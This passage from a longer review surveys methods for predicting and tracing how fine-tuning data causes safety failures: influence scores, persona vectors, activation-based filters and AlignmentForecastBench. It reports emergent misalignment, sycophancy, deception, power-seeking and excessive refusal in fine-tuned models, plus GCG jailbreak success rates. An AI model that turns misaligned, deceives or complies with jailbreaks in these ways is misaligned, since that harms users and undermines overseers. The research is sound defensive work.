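Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safety training even if none of the data looks harmful. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that a small subset of the data accounts for much of this loss and that gradients can help identify it. Reddy and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples picked by gradient raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The models He and colleagues used are now old, but their result is still one of the clearest cases in which scores for single examples predicted a change that wasn't apparent from the text.

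Reddy and colleagues then tried a harder case, emergent misalignment. They used the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples from the original work. Their two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, had been fine-tuned by others on the insecure examples. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and kept the clearly misaligned answers. They then scored each coding example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers. If the scores capture the link between insecure code and broad misbehaviour, insecure examples should score higher than secure ones.

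The influence scores distinguished insecure examples from secure ones in both models, with an AUC of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. The Mistral result is strong, since the two kinds of example look very similar. However, each model had trained only on the insecure examples, so the scores may partly reflect which examples the model had already learned. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help test this.

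A forecast has to use the model before fine-tuning, where the signal mostly vanished. The AUC fell to 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so in Mistral the secure examples scored slightly higher. With 6,000 examples of each kind, the sampling error is only about 0.005, so these departures from 0.5 are probably not due to chance in the choice of coding examples. But they are too small to be useful, and they point in opposite directions. The AUC did not reliably increase with model size. Among Qwen coding models without the fine-tuning, it rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell at 32 billion.

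The signal also did not carry over reliably between model families. Gradients computed with the fine-tuned Mistral model on Qwen's misaligned answers still gave an AUC of 0.832. But gradients computed with the fine-tuned Qwen model on Mistral's answers gave an AUC of only 0.247, which means that secure code scored higher about three-quarters of the time.

### Filtering a large dataset

Reddy and colleagues had more success with a filter. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model without any special fine-tuning, to compare the gradient of each Tulu 3 example with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset. They then removed the 20% of examples with the most similar gradients and called the result SafeTulu. For comparison, they removed 20% at random, 20% that a language model judged least safe, and 20% chosen by He and colleagues' method. They trained four models on each version,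 with three random seeds, and attacked them with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

| Attack success (%) | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random removal | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Language-model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Earlier gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
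| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu had the lowest attack success in all four models. For the three smaller ones, it reduced attack success by up to 22% relative to the full dataset, or about 11 percentage points. The relative reduction was larger for the 8B model, but random removal accounts for some of it. SafeTulu also did best against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns. Scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those of the full dataset.

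In the smaller Llama model, attack success fell steadily as the filter removed up to 20% of the data, but it was back up to 39.0% at 40%, probably because the filter had begun to discard examples that support safety. Even at 20%, the filter removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets that contain many harmful requests, and at least one of the removed examples was a plain refusal. This suggests that the score tracks an example's topic as well as the behaviour it teaches.

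The filter worked with a model that had no special fine-tuning, whereas the emergent misalignment test largely failed without it. Reddy and colleagues suggest that insecure code is less directly linked to unrelated misbehaviour than instruction data is to unsafe answers. The insecure code link may therefore depend more on the particular model and on how far training has progressed. This is plausible, because the filter looked for data that resembles unsafe answers in its effect on the model, while the other test required a connection between two very different domains.

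The two tests also set different standards, because a filter can reduce harm even if its ranking is poor. Suppose harmful examples are rare and the scores of harmful and harmless examples follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of only 0.6, removing the top-scoring 20% of examples would catch about 31% of the harmful ones, compared with 20% for random removal. Reddy and colleagues did not measure how accurately SafeTulu's filter classified single examples, so the filter's success could come from a weak signal spread over a very large dataset.

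### Checking the scores by retraining

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained models to test whether influence scores reflect real effects. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, which made it broadly misaligned. To compute the scores, they sampled answers from this misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by how aligned a judge rated it relative to other answers to the same question. This weighting cancels much of what aligned and misaligned answers have in common, as the subtraction in DPO does.

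After training on all the bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the data barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. Each result comes from 12 retraining runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The scores were also informative between these extremes. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the data into ten groups by influence and trained a model on each, misalignment generally rose with influence. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the least influential tenth lowered misalignment by about 20 percentage points and the most influential tenth raised it by about 20. However, some of this may reflect how well the model learned the narrow task, since training on the least influential 20% also reduced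 bad career advice from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

A filter that uses only the text was less effective on this data. WildGuard, a harmful-content classifier, correctly labelled all the advice as harmful, but removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect. Paulo and colleagues then mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores based on EK-FAC. Filtering by influence still changed misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, so identifying bad examples is a different task from identifying the most damaging ones.

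The most damaging examples also differed between models. For the car advice dataset, influence scores from different models mostly had Spearman correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and for the other two datasets some correlations were negative. Scores from repeated runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than using Olmo's own scores. SafeTulu's success across several model families may therefore not extend to emergent misalignment.

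These experiments strongly support using influence scores to explain misalignment after it appears. They give less support for using the scores to predict it, because the scores came from a model that was already misaligned, and because every dataset has a most influential example, even if training on that dataset causes no harm.

### Concepts instead of examples

Influence on a particular answer can reflect its wording or topic more than the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore measured influence on a direction in the model's activations, such as a persona vector for "evil". Let $a(t)$ be the activations on a test example and $v$ the direction. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of $v \cdot a(t)$, which measures how strongly the concept is present:

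$$\nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot a(t)\big)^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

Kowal and colleagues then simplified this formula in three steps. First, they dropped the Hessian. Second, they ignored how parameter changes affect activations, which leaves a comparison between $v$ and the gradient of the training loss with respect to activations. Third, they approximated that gradient by the difference between the activations on the training response and on the model's own response to the same prompt. The resulting score, projection difference, measures how far the training response lies from the model's usual behaviour in the direction of the concept. The vector filter, a version that takes even less compute, omits the model's own response.

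Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations to Concept Influence. This overstates the connection, because the second step replaces a complicated matrix with the identity without bounding the error. The case for using these scores therefore depends on how well they perform.

The vector filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples and projection difference took 142. An ordinary influence function took about 1,160 seconds, excluding the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B with datasets of misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed examples by score, retrained the model and had a judge rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence worked best overall. The vector filter and projection difference beat ordinary influence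 functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the behaviour being tested. On the mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like evil answers, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient-based methods.

The low-compute scores also did well on a real dataset of conversations between people and an assistant. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. A developer can compute both low-compute scores before any fine-tuning, because they require only the original model.

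### Do influence functions work on language models?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the most influential example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. With equal numbers of each kind, three influence methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time for Llama. With 230 harmless examples, they were right at most 7.3% of the time, below the 8% expected from random guessing. Comparing representations instead was right 97.7% of the time. It also did better than the influence methods at matching test examples to training examples with the same emotion label, type of grammatical change or hidden trigger phrase.

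Li, Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that damping can make the approximate inverse Hessian close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix, so applying it has almost no effect despite the computation it takes. This fits their finding that methods with and without a Hessian often performed similarly. The second is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The influence methods performed poorly and erratically even as the model converged, possibly because the model's gradients no longer pointed consistently towards a minimum.

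The third is that changes in parameters may not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is a weak argument against influence functions, because they depend on the direction of the movement as well as its length, and two steps of the same length can have opposite effects on the test loss.

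The design of the tests also favoured representations. The correct answer was always a training example of the same kind as the test example, such as another harmful request, and text of the same kind usually produces similar activations. Kowal and colleagues' low-compute scores also did well in this situation. Emergent misalignment is different because the training data and the resulting behaviour look unrelated, and gradient-based methods were more reliable there. However, Li, Zhao and colleagues also ran some retraining tests, and on two of three datasets the examples picked by representation produced better models than those picked by influence, so their criticism doesn't rest only on how they labelled the data.

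Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the models learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether influence methods could find those sentences. For one kind of "there are" sentence, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the target pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a simple keyword search found them every time. For facts, at most 35% contained the target. Many high-scoring sentences without the target were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

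The Hessian mattered more here than in the tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three influence methods, and K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent. In Paulo and colleagues' retraining tests, by contrast, EK-FAC was only slightly better than the gradient cosine. So how much the Hessian correction helps seems to depend on the task, and SimpleLoRIF's results show that a filter can be useful without it. For reflexives and one other pattern, Sindlinger and colleagues also had to subtract the influence on an incorrect sentence from the influence on the correct one, which again suggests that contrasting pairs make gradients more informative.

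Even an accurate ranking doesn't give the size of an effect. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked influence scores for grammar against 270 retrained models, but cautions that this does not show that the scores predict the size of the effect of removal. Influence functions may also miss redundancy, as with the near-copies discussed earlier. Many of the medical-honesty model's training examples probably teach the same lesson in slightly different words. Each could have a low score even if together they changed how honest the model is about code.

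## The case for overlap between internal representations

Gradient methods start from how an example would change the model's parameters, while representation methods start from the activations it produces. The rationale for using activations is that what a model learns from a text depends on how it represents that text. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) makes this argument for preference data. The paper argues that reading the dataset with a separate language model gives only a guess about what training will teach, whereas the activations show which concepts the model being trained computes on each example. Goodfire, an interpretability company, sells a tool based on this idea.

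Activations also take less compute than gradients. One forward pass gives a few thousand numbers per layer, while a gradient also needs a backward pass and is far larger. Activations may be less noisy too. In the tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, comparing activations matched harmful answers to harmful training examples, while influence methods did no better than chance.

It is less obvious why a model's activations before training should predict the effects of that training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the activations at some layer. If that vector points in a trait's direction, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering, which adds the trait's direction to the activations while the model writes. On this account, training on insecure code shifts a model in the "evil" direction because this shift fits the data more efficiently than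 learning a habit specific to code.

This picture would also justify the weakest step in Kowal and colleagues' derivation of projection difference, which replaces a complicated matrix with the identity. The matrix would be exactly the identity if training could only add a constant vector at the chosen layer. Real fine-tuning changes much more, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some evidence that a constant shift is a fair approximation. They measured the average change in activations that fine-tuning caused on training prompts, then added it to the original model's activations on other prompts. This brought the activations closer to those of the fine-tuned model halfway through the network. There were exceptions at the last layer.

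### Extracting a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe it step by step. To extract a vector for "evil", a researcher writes instructions that elicit the trait and others that suppress it, and the model answers questions under both. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for whether it shows the intended behaviour and for whether it is coherent. The researcher discards answers that score too low on either. For each remaining answer, the researcher averages the activations at one layer over all the word fragments the model generated. The persona vector is the average for the answers that show the trait, $\bar{h}^{+}$, minus the average for those that show its opposite, $\bar{h}^{-}$:

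$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction, which gave 100 answers per trait. The filter matters because a model sometimes doesn't follow the instruction, and without the filter its ordinary answers would enter the "evil" average and blur the difference.

Steering can check the result, since adding the vector should make the trait more common. A forecast also depends on the direction keeping its meaning as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on Olmo-3-7B with vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. The first vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished model after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. This is reassuring, because a typical fine-tuning run changes a model far less than pretraining does. However,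 the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees. So two vectors can steer a model towards the same trait but give quite different projections for the same data.

Some traits are also harder to measure than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared projections onto persona vectors with the level of each trait in a system prompt. $R^2$, the share of variation in one that the other accounts for, was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but about 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination. The test didn't involve fine-tuning. Still, honesty is probably closer to hallucination and sycophancy than to formality, so the developer of the medical-honesty model would probably be working with a trait that is harder to measure.

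### Scoring a dataset before training

Projection difference compares the training responses with what the model would have written anyway. For each prompt $x_i$, let $y_i$ be the training response and $y_i'$ the model's own response. Let $a$ be the average activations over a response, and let $\hat{v}$ be the persona vector scaled to length 1. The score for a dataset of $n$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{v}\cdot\big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\big]$$

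Suppose a toy model has two activations. Its honest answers average $(5, 4)$ and its dishonest answers average $(2, 0)$, so the vector for honesty is $(3, 4)$. Its length is 5, which gives $\hat{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The developer wants to score two examples of medical advice:

| Example | Training response | Projection | Model's own response | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 1.4 |
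| 2 | (2, 6) | 6.0 | (4, 5) | 6.4 | -0.4 |
| Average | | 5.4 | | 4.9 | 0.5 |

The average difference is 0.5, so the method predicts that training will make the model more honest. The vector filter, which uses only the projections of the training responses, would rank the second example above the first. But the model's own answer to the second prompt is already more honest than the training response, so that example should make the model slightly less honest. Kowal and colleagues note more generally that a raw projection can be high for text similar to what the model already writes, and the model has little to learn from such text.

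Chen, Arditi and colleagues used persona vectors to predict and control the personality shifts that follow narrow fine-tuning, and to identify the training data that would cause them. Kowal and colleagues used the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in the filtering tests described earlier. In those tests, projection difference was less reliable on data unlike the behaviour being tested. Sun and colleagues used a related score to predict changes in Olmo's values from its DPO data alone, with a Spearman correlation of 0.741.

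### Adding a dataset's average to the activations

Projection difference is measured in units of activation, so it doesn't directly predict how often a model will misbehave. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict that rate. Before training the model, they run it on the training examples and average its activations at the last word fragment in each layer. They then multiply this average by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations while it answers test questions. Their forecast is the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. This method requires test questions but no persona vector or contrasting responses.

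Wang and colleagues mainly tested the method on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. Human annotators and language models had removed any example that appeared to concern the target. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o then detected any bias in the data. The results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that name the target, were:

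| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. But for Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that 23.2% of answers would name pandas, and the actual figure was 63.4%. The method was usually right that a preference would rise, which is impressive when the text gave no sign of it, but it was often badly wrong about how much.

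The forecasts are probably low because there is a limit to how strongly one can alter activations. Adding a vector averaged from only four of the Reagan examples raised the rate from 9.4% to 15.6% at strength 1 and to 17.6% at strength 2. At strength 3, the model wrote nonsense and the rate fell to zero. Fine-tuning can raise a preference to 98% without breaking the model, so it must do more than add this one vector.

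The choice of strength also weakens the test. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result". For harmless instruction data with no safety topics, a strength of 1 gave an unsafe rate of 46.9% and a strength of 2 gave 52.1%. They reported 52.1%, although 46.9% was closer to the 44.9% measured after fine-tuning, so "best" seems to mean highest. Choosing the highest rate makes it hard to predict a fall, which may explain the error on New York. A stricter test would set the strength using some datasets and predict results for others. Every example in the preference datasets also came from the biased source. In a mixed dataset, the average could hide a few damaging examples, just as a task gradient can.

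### Forecasts without a named trait

A developer often doesn't know which side effect to look for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) therefore forecast changes in many concepts at once. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as refusals or religious scripture. Bhalla and colleagues group related features into clusters.

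The method is designed for the preference pairs used in DPO. It sorts the pairs into groups by the concepts that appear in either response. Within each group, it measures how much more often a feature cluster is active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. It then subtracts the same difference for the rest of the dataset, because chosen responses may activate a feature more often throughout the dataset, for example if they are longer.

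Suppose that, for requests for crime stories, refusal features are active in 20% of chosen responses and 50% of rejected ones. For other requests, they are active in 12% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones. The score is $-30 - 2 = -32$ percentage points, so DPO should make the model less likely to refuse requests for crime stories.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Comparing the predicted and actual changes in the features of the model's answers after DPO gave an $R^2$ of 0.9. A version that makes predictions for particular kinds of prompt had an $R^2$ of 0.58. This task is harder because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data.

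The analysis also found problems that few developers would have thought to test for. Some pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests presented as fiction. Others rewarded links to resources on sensitive topics, and after DPO the model produced more of these links, almost all of them made up.

The $R^2$ of 0.9 is strong evidence that activations can predict what a model will learn from a preference dataset on familiar prompts. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because the test prompts came from Dolci itself. The same autoencoder measured both the prediction and the outcome, so correctly predicting a change in a feature that mostly tracks formatting could count as a success even if the model's behaviour didn't change in any important way.

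The method predicted that DPO would weaken refusals, and the model did become less safe on separate benchmarks of harmful requests. The evidence of transfer is weaker for sycophancy. The data contained a clear signal for it, but sycophancy increased only on odd prompts, such as nonsensical theories of physics, and Goodfire describes the results of its general sycophancy tests as approximately neutral.

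### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Activations can also help explain a change that has already happened. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies a failure that arose during ordinary DPO training of OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

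They collected 150 prompts on which the two versions behaved differently. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the SFT model and subtracted the activations on the refusal from those on the compliant answer. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the behaviour. For every DPO pair, they similarly subtracted the activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behaviour's direction.

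Many of the top pairs were apparently mislabelled, with a compliant answer marked as chosen and a refusal marked as rejected. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on the top pairs reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. Because Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model, these results show that the selected pairs contributed to the harmful behaviour.

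The method also beat a version of LESS adapted to DPO, and took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with 128 for LESS. However, LESS and a language-model judge both beat the method when Xiao and Aranguri removed the smallest number of pairs they tried. As tested, the method can't predict the failure before training, because it needs answers from the model after DPO to compute the direction. A developer who already feared this failure could write compliant answers by hand and compute a direction before training, but Xiao and Aranguri didn't test that.

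A broader test was much less favourable. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports attempts to remove the data behind a range of OLMo's behaviours, using probes, other activation-based methods, gradient-based methods and language-model judges. For most behaviours, no method beat removing data at random. For example, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but filtering out 10% of the data didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often. The methods did work on a mixture of harmless data and data that causes emergent misalignment, where the language-model judge performed best, followed by the probe.

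The post also reports that training on a narrow subset, such as coding problems alone, can reproduce most of the general assistant-like behaviours. These behaviours may therefore not depend on particular examples. If so, a projection near zero wouldn't guarantee that a trait will stay the same, because a model can learn most of an assistant's manner from data that shows little of it.

### Overlap between prompts

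All of these methods compare responses or whole examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues instead compared prompts alone, to find out why emergent misalignment affects some questions more than others. They fine-tuned two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on insecure code or risky financial advice.

Before fine-tuning, they found the 128 main directions in which activations varied across the training prompts, then measured how much of each test question's activation vector lay in those directions. After fine-tuning, they measured how closely the change in activations on each test question resembled the changes on the training prompts. Questions with more overlap changed in ways more similar to the training prompts. With activations taken at the prompt's last token, overlap accounted for 83.9% of the variation in this similarity at layer 32, but only 26.3% at layer 64, the last layer. Overlap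 with random directions accounted for 3% to 4%.

This result is about changes in activations, not in parameters or behaviour. Activations on two questions can change in similar ways without the answers being equally harmful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* suggests that the overlap could also help explain which questions get misaligned answers. A separate analysis supports the weaker claim that activations on a question before fine-tuning can help predict how aligned the answer will be afterwards, with an $R^2$ of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fitted that relationship to scores from models they had already fine-tuned, so a developer would need results from earlier training runs to use it.

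We also can't tell from the prompts alone what the training responses teach. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues built two datasets from the same chemistry questions, one with the highest-voted answers from an online forum and one with the lowest-voted. Both made the model more misaligned, but the lowest-voted answers had a larger effect. Prompt overlap can't predict this difference because it is the same for both datasets. For the medical-honesty model, prompt overlap might help identify which coding questions the model will answer differently after training, but it would be the same if the medical advice were dishonest.

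### When a positive projection misleads

Projection difference needs more preparation than a gradient comparison, which works on any two existing datasets. The developer must name a trait in advance and obtain responses that show the trait and others that show its opposite. The method is useful for a known trait like sycophancy, but a developer could easily miss sycophancy about nonsensical physics. A model may also fail to produce the necessary examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure couldn't extract a direction for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes solved the problem.

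Even with a good set of examples, the vector may capture more than the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) warns that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. Training responses that are no more sycophantic than the model's own answers could then still have a positive projection on a sycophancy vector, because the two differ in how often they refuse.

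Fine-tuning also moves models in some directions regardless of what the data teaches. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned on a different trait. It measured the average change in each version's activations on 50 neutral prompts. The cosine between changes was positive for all 276 pairs of versions, even when the two traits tended to be opposites in behaviour. About half the length of each change lay along a single shared direction, which by itself would contribute about 0.27 to each cosine.

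If a persona vector partly points in that shared direction, almost any fine-tuning will seem to strengthen the trait. The developer should therefore compare the score with that of a control dataset, such as ordinary medical advice in the same style. In the toy example, the honest advice scored 0.5. If ordinary advice scored 0.6, the 0.5 would be no reason to expect the model to become more honest.

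How far a behaviour spreads also depends on which layers the developer updates. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and measured how far the behaviour spread to other topics. They converted the rates of unsafe answers to a scale on which a rise from 50% to 84% is one unit. When they updated only the three layers nearest the input, each one-unit rise in unsafe medical advice came with a 0.63-unit rise in unsafe do-it-yourself advice. When they updated only the three layers nearest the output, the rise was 0.37 units.

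If 10% of do-it-yourself answers were unsafe at first, a rise in unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84% would raise the do-it-yourself figure to about 26% in the first case and 18% in the second. Updating the later layers led to less spread for all ten pairs of topics that Mukherjee and colleagues tested for unsafe advice, but for sycophancy the choice of layers made almost no difference. A projection computed from the starting model and the data would be the same whichever layers the developer trained.

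## The case for reading the training data instead

The developer of the medical-honesty model could also predict transfer by reading the training data instead of examining the model's internals. Someone who reads a few hundred answers may notice that they all admit the evidence is thin, and guess that a model trained on them will admit other kinds of doubt too. On this view, transfer depends mainly on what the data teaches, and a capable language model can judge that from the text. Results from earlier training runs then show how often a given behaviour changes. This kind of forecast doesn't require access to the weights, so an outside auditor or a customer fine-tuning a proprietary model through a company's interface could make one.

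### Why surface resemblance isn't enough

Reading a dataset is different from measuring its similarity to a benchmark. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned more than 1,000 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. They measured the similarity between datasets and benchmarks with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their embeddings. The scores had a correlation of 0.112 with the gains from training, which was not statistically significant and accounted for only about 1% of the variation in those gains.

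Perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, was a better predictor. Datasets with lower perplexity for the base model generally led to larger gains. However, computing perplexity requires running the model, so this result partly supports measuring the model instead of reading the data. The benchmarks mostly tested skills such as mathematics and coding, and only a few came close to testing values.

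In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) separated what a problem is about from how one solves it. They combined two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two approaches, finding a quantity that stays fixed and counting the same collection in two ways. They then fine-tuned five models on one combination at a time and tested them on the others. Training on the same approach in a different topic beat training on the same topic with a different approach by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, with number theory, geometry and two other approaches, the advantage was 14.3 points. Same-approach training did better for every model and every target, 40 comparisons in all, even though the same-topic problems looked more like the test problems. In the first experiment, same-topic training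 made one model, Qwen3-4B, worse by an average of 6.3 points.

This counts against using text similarity to predict transfer, but it is encouraging for reading the data. Three language models had labelled the approach in each solution, and Goudarzi and colleagues kept only the problems on which all three agreed. So language models could identify the property that mattered for transfer by reading the text, at least in these clear cases. In the medical-honesty data, the corresponding property is probably the habit of admitting when evidence is weak, which has little to do with medicine.

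### AlignmentForecastBench

Chen and colleagues tested forecasts made from data with AlignmentForecastBench, a set of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a particular failure emerge. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and excessive refusal.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers with one kind of flaw in one field, such as invented statistics in medical answers or false confidence in financial forecasts. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of ordinary assistant data, and ten of these have flawed examples mixed in at rates of 10% to 50%.

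To measure a failure, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with the help of language models. Each has four answers, exactly one of them misaligned. The model answers each question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after, and its score is the share of misaligned answers. The increase must be statistically significant, but with 200 paired results a rise of half a percentage point can be enough, so the average increase must also exceed a floor:

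$$\tau = \mu + K s$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes after fine-tuning the same model on the six harmless datasets. Chen and colleagues chose $K$ separately for each model so that at most 5% of harmless results not used to set the floor would exceed it. Suppose harmless fine-tuning raises a model's sycophancy by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and $K$ is 2. Sycophancy then has to rise by more than 1.3 points to count as having emerged.

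A case can still be labeled positive when the increase is very small. The floor is close to zero on very stable models, and 15% of the positive cases outside the harmless datasets had an increase of less than one point. These small increases don't explain the forecasting results, though, since dropping them from the test barely changed the scores.

Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, along with nine datasets. They fitted their forecaster on the 12 weaker models and 20 other datasets, so each of the 426 test questions concerns a new model and a new dataset. A developer who has results from older models and needs a forecast for a stronger one is in a similar position.

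### Four signals and a logistic regression

Chen and colleagues call their best method the decomposed forecaster because it splits the forecast into four signals. The base rate, $\alpha$, is how often the failure emerged in the earlier training runs. The model's starting rate, $b$, is how often it chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

The other two signals come from reading the dataset. GPT-5, acting as an auditor, samples about 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, searches the rest for patterns, and writes a report of at most 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the report and some of the examples, and scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushes a model towards the failure in question. The coherence, $\gamma$, is the average of five such scores. The last signal, $B$, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. It is included because emergent misalignment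 spreads, so data that strongly teaches one failure often causes others. $B$ had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures a dataset caused.

A logistic regression adds up the signals with fixed weights and converts the total to a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(-1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha + 2.40\,B - 0.50\,\gamma - 0.19\,b)$$

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training set. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If $B$ and $\gamma$ are both one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%. If $\alpha$ is also one standard deviation above average, meaning the failure is unusually common, the forecast is 71%.

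$\gamma$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The negative weight on $\gamma$ therefore isn't reliable evidence that pushing a model towards a failure makes that failure less likely. Dropping $\gamma$ leaves the results essentially unchanged, so the forecast depends on how corrupting the data is in general, and hardly at all on which failure it targets.

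| Forecaster | AUC |
|---|---|
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |
| Frontier models shown weaker models' results on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Base rate and starting rate, without reading the data | 0.736 |
| Base rate alone | 0.713 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Frontier models asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Target models forecasting themselves | 0.448 |

The decomposed forecaster also had the best Brier score, 0.134. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the forecaster's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. So the result doesn't depend on one lucky split, although accuracy varies a lot with the models and datasets in the test.

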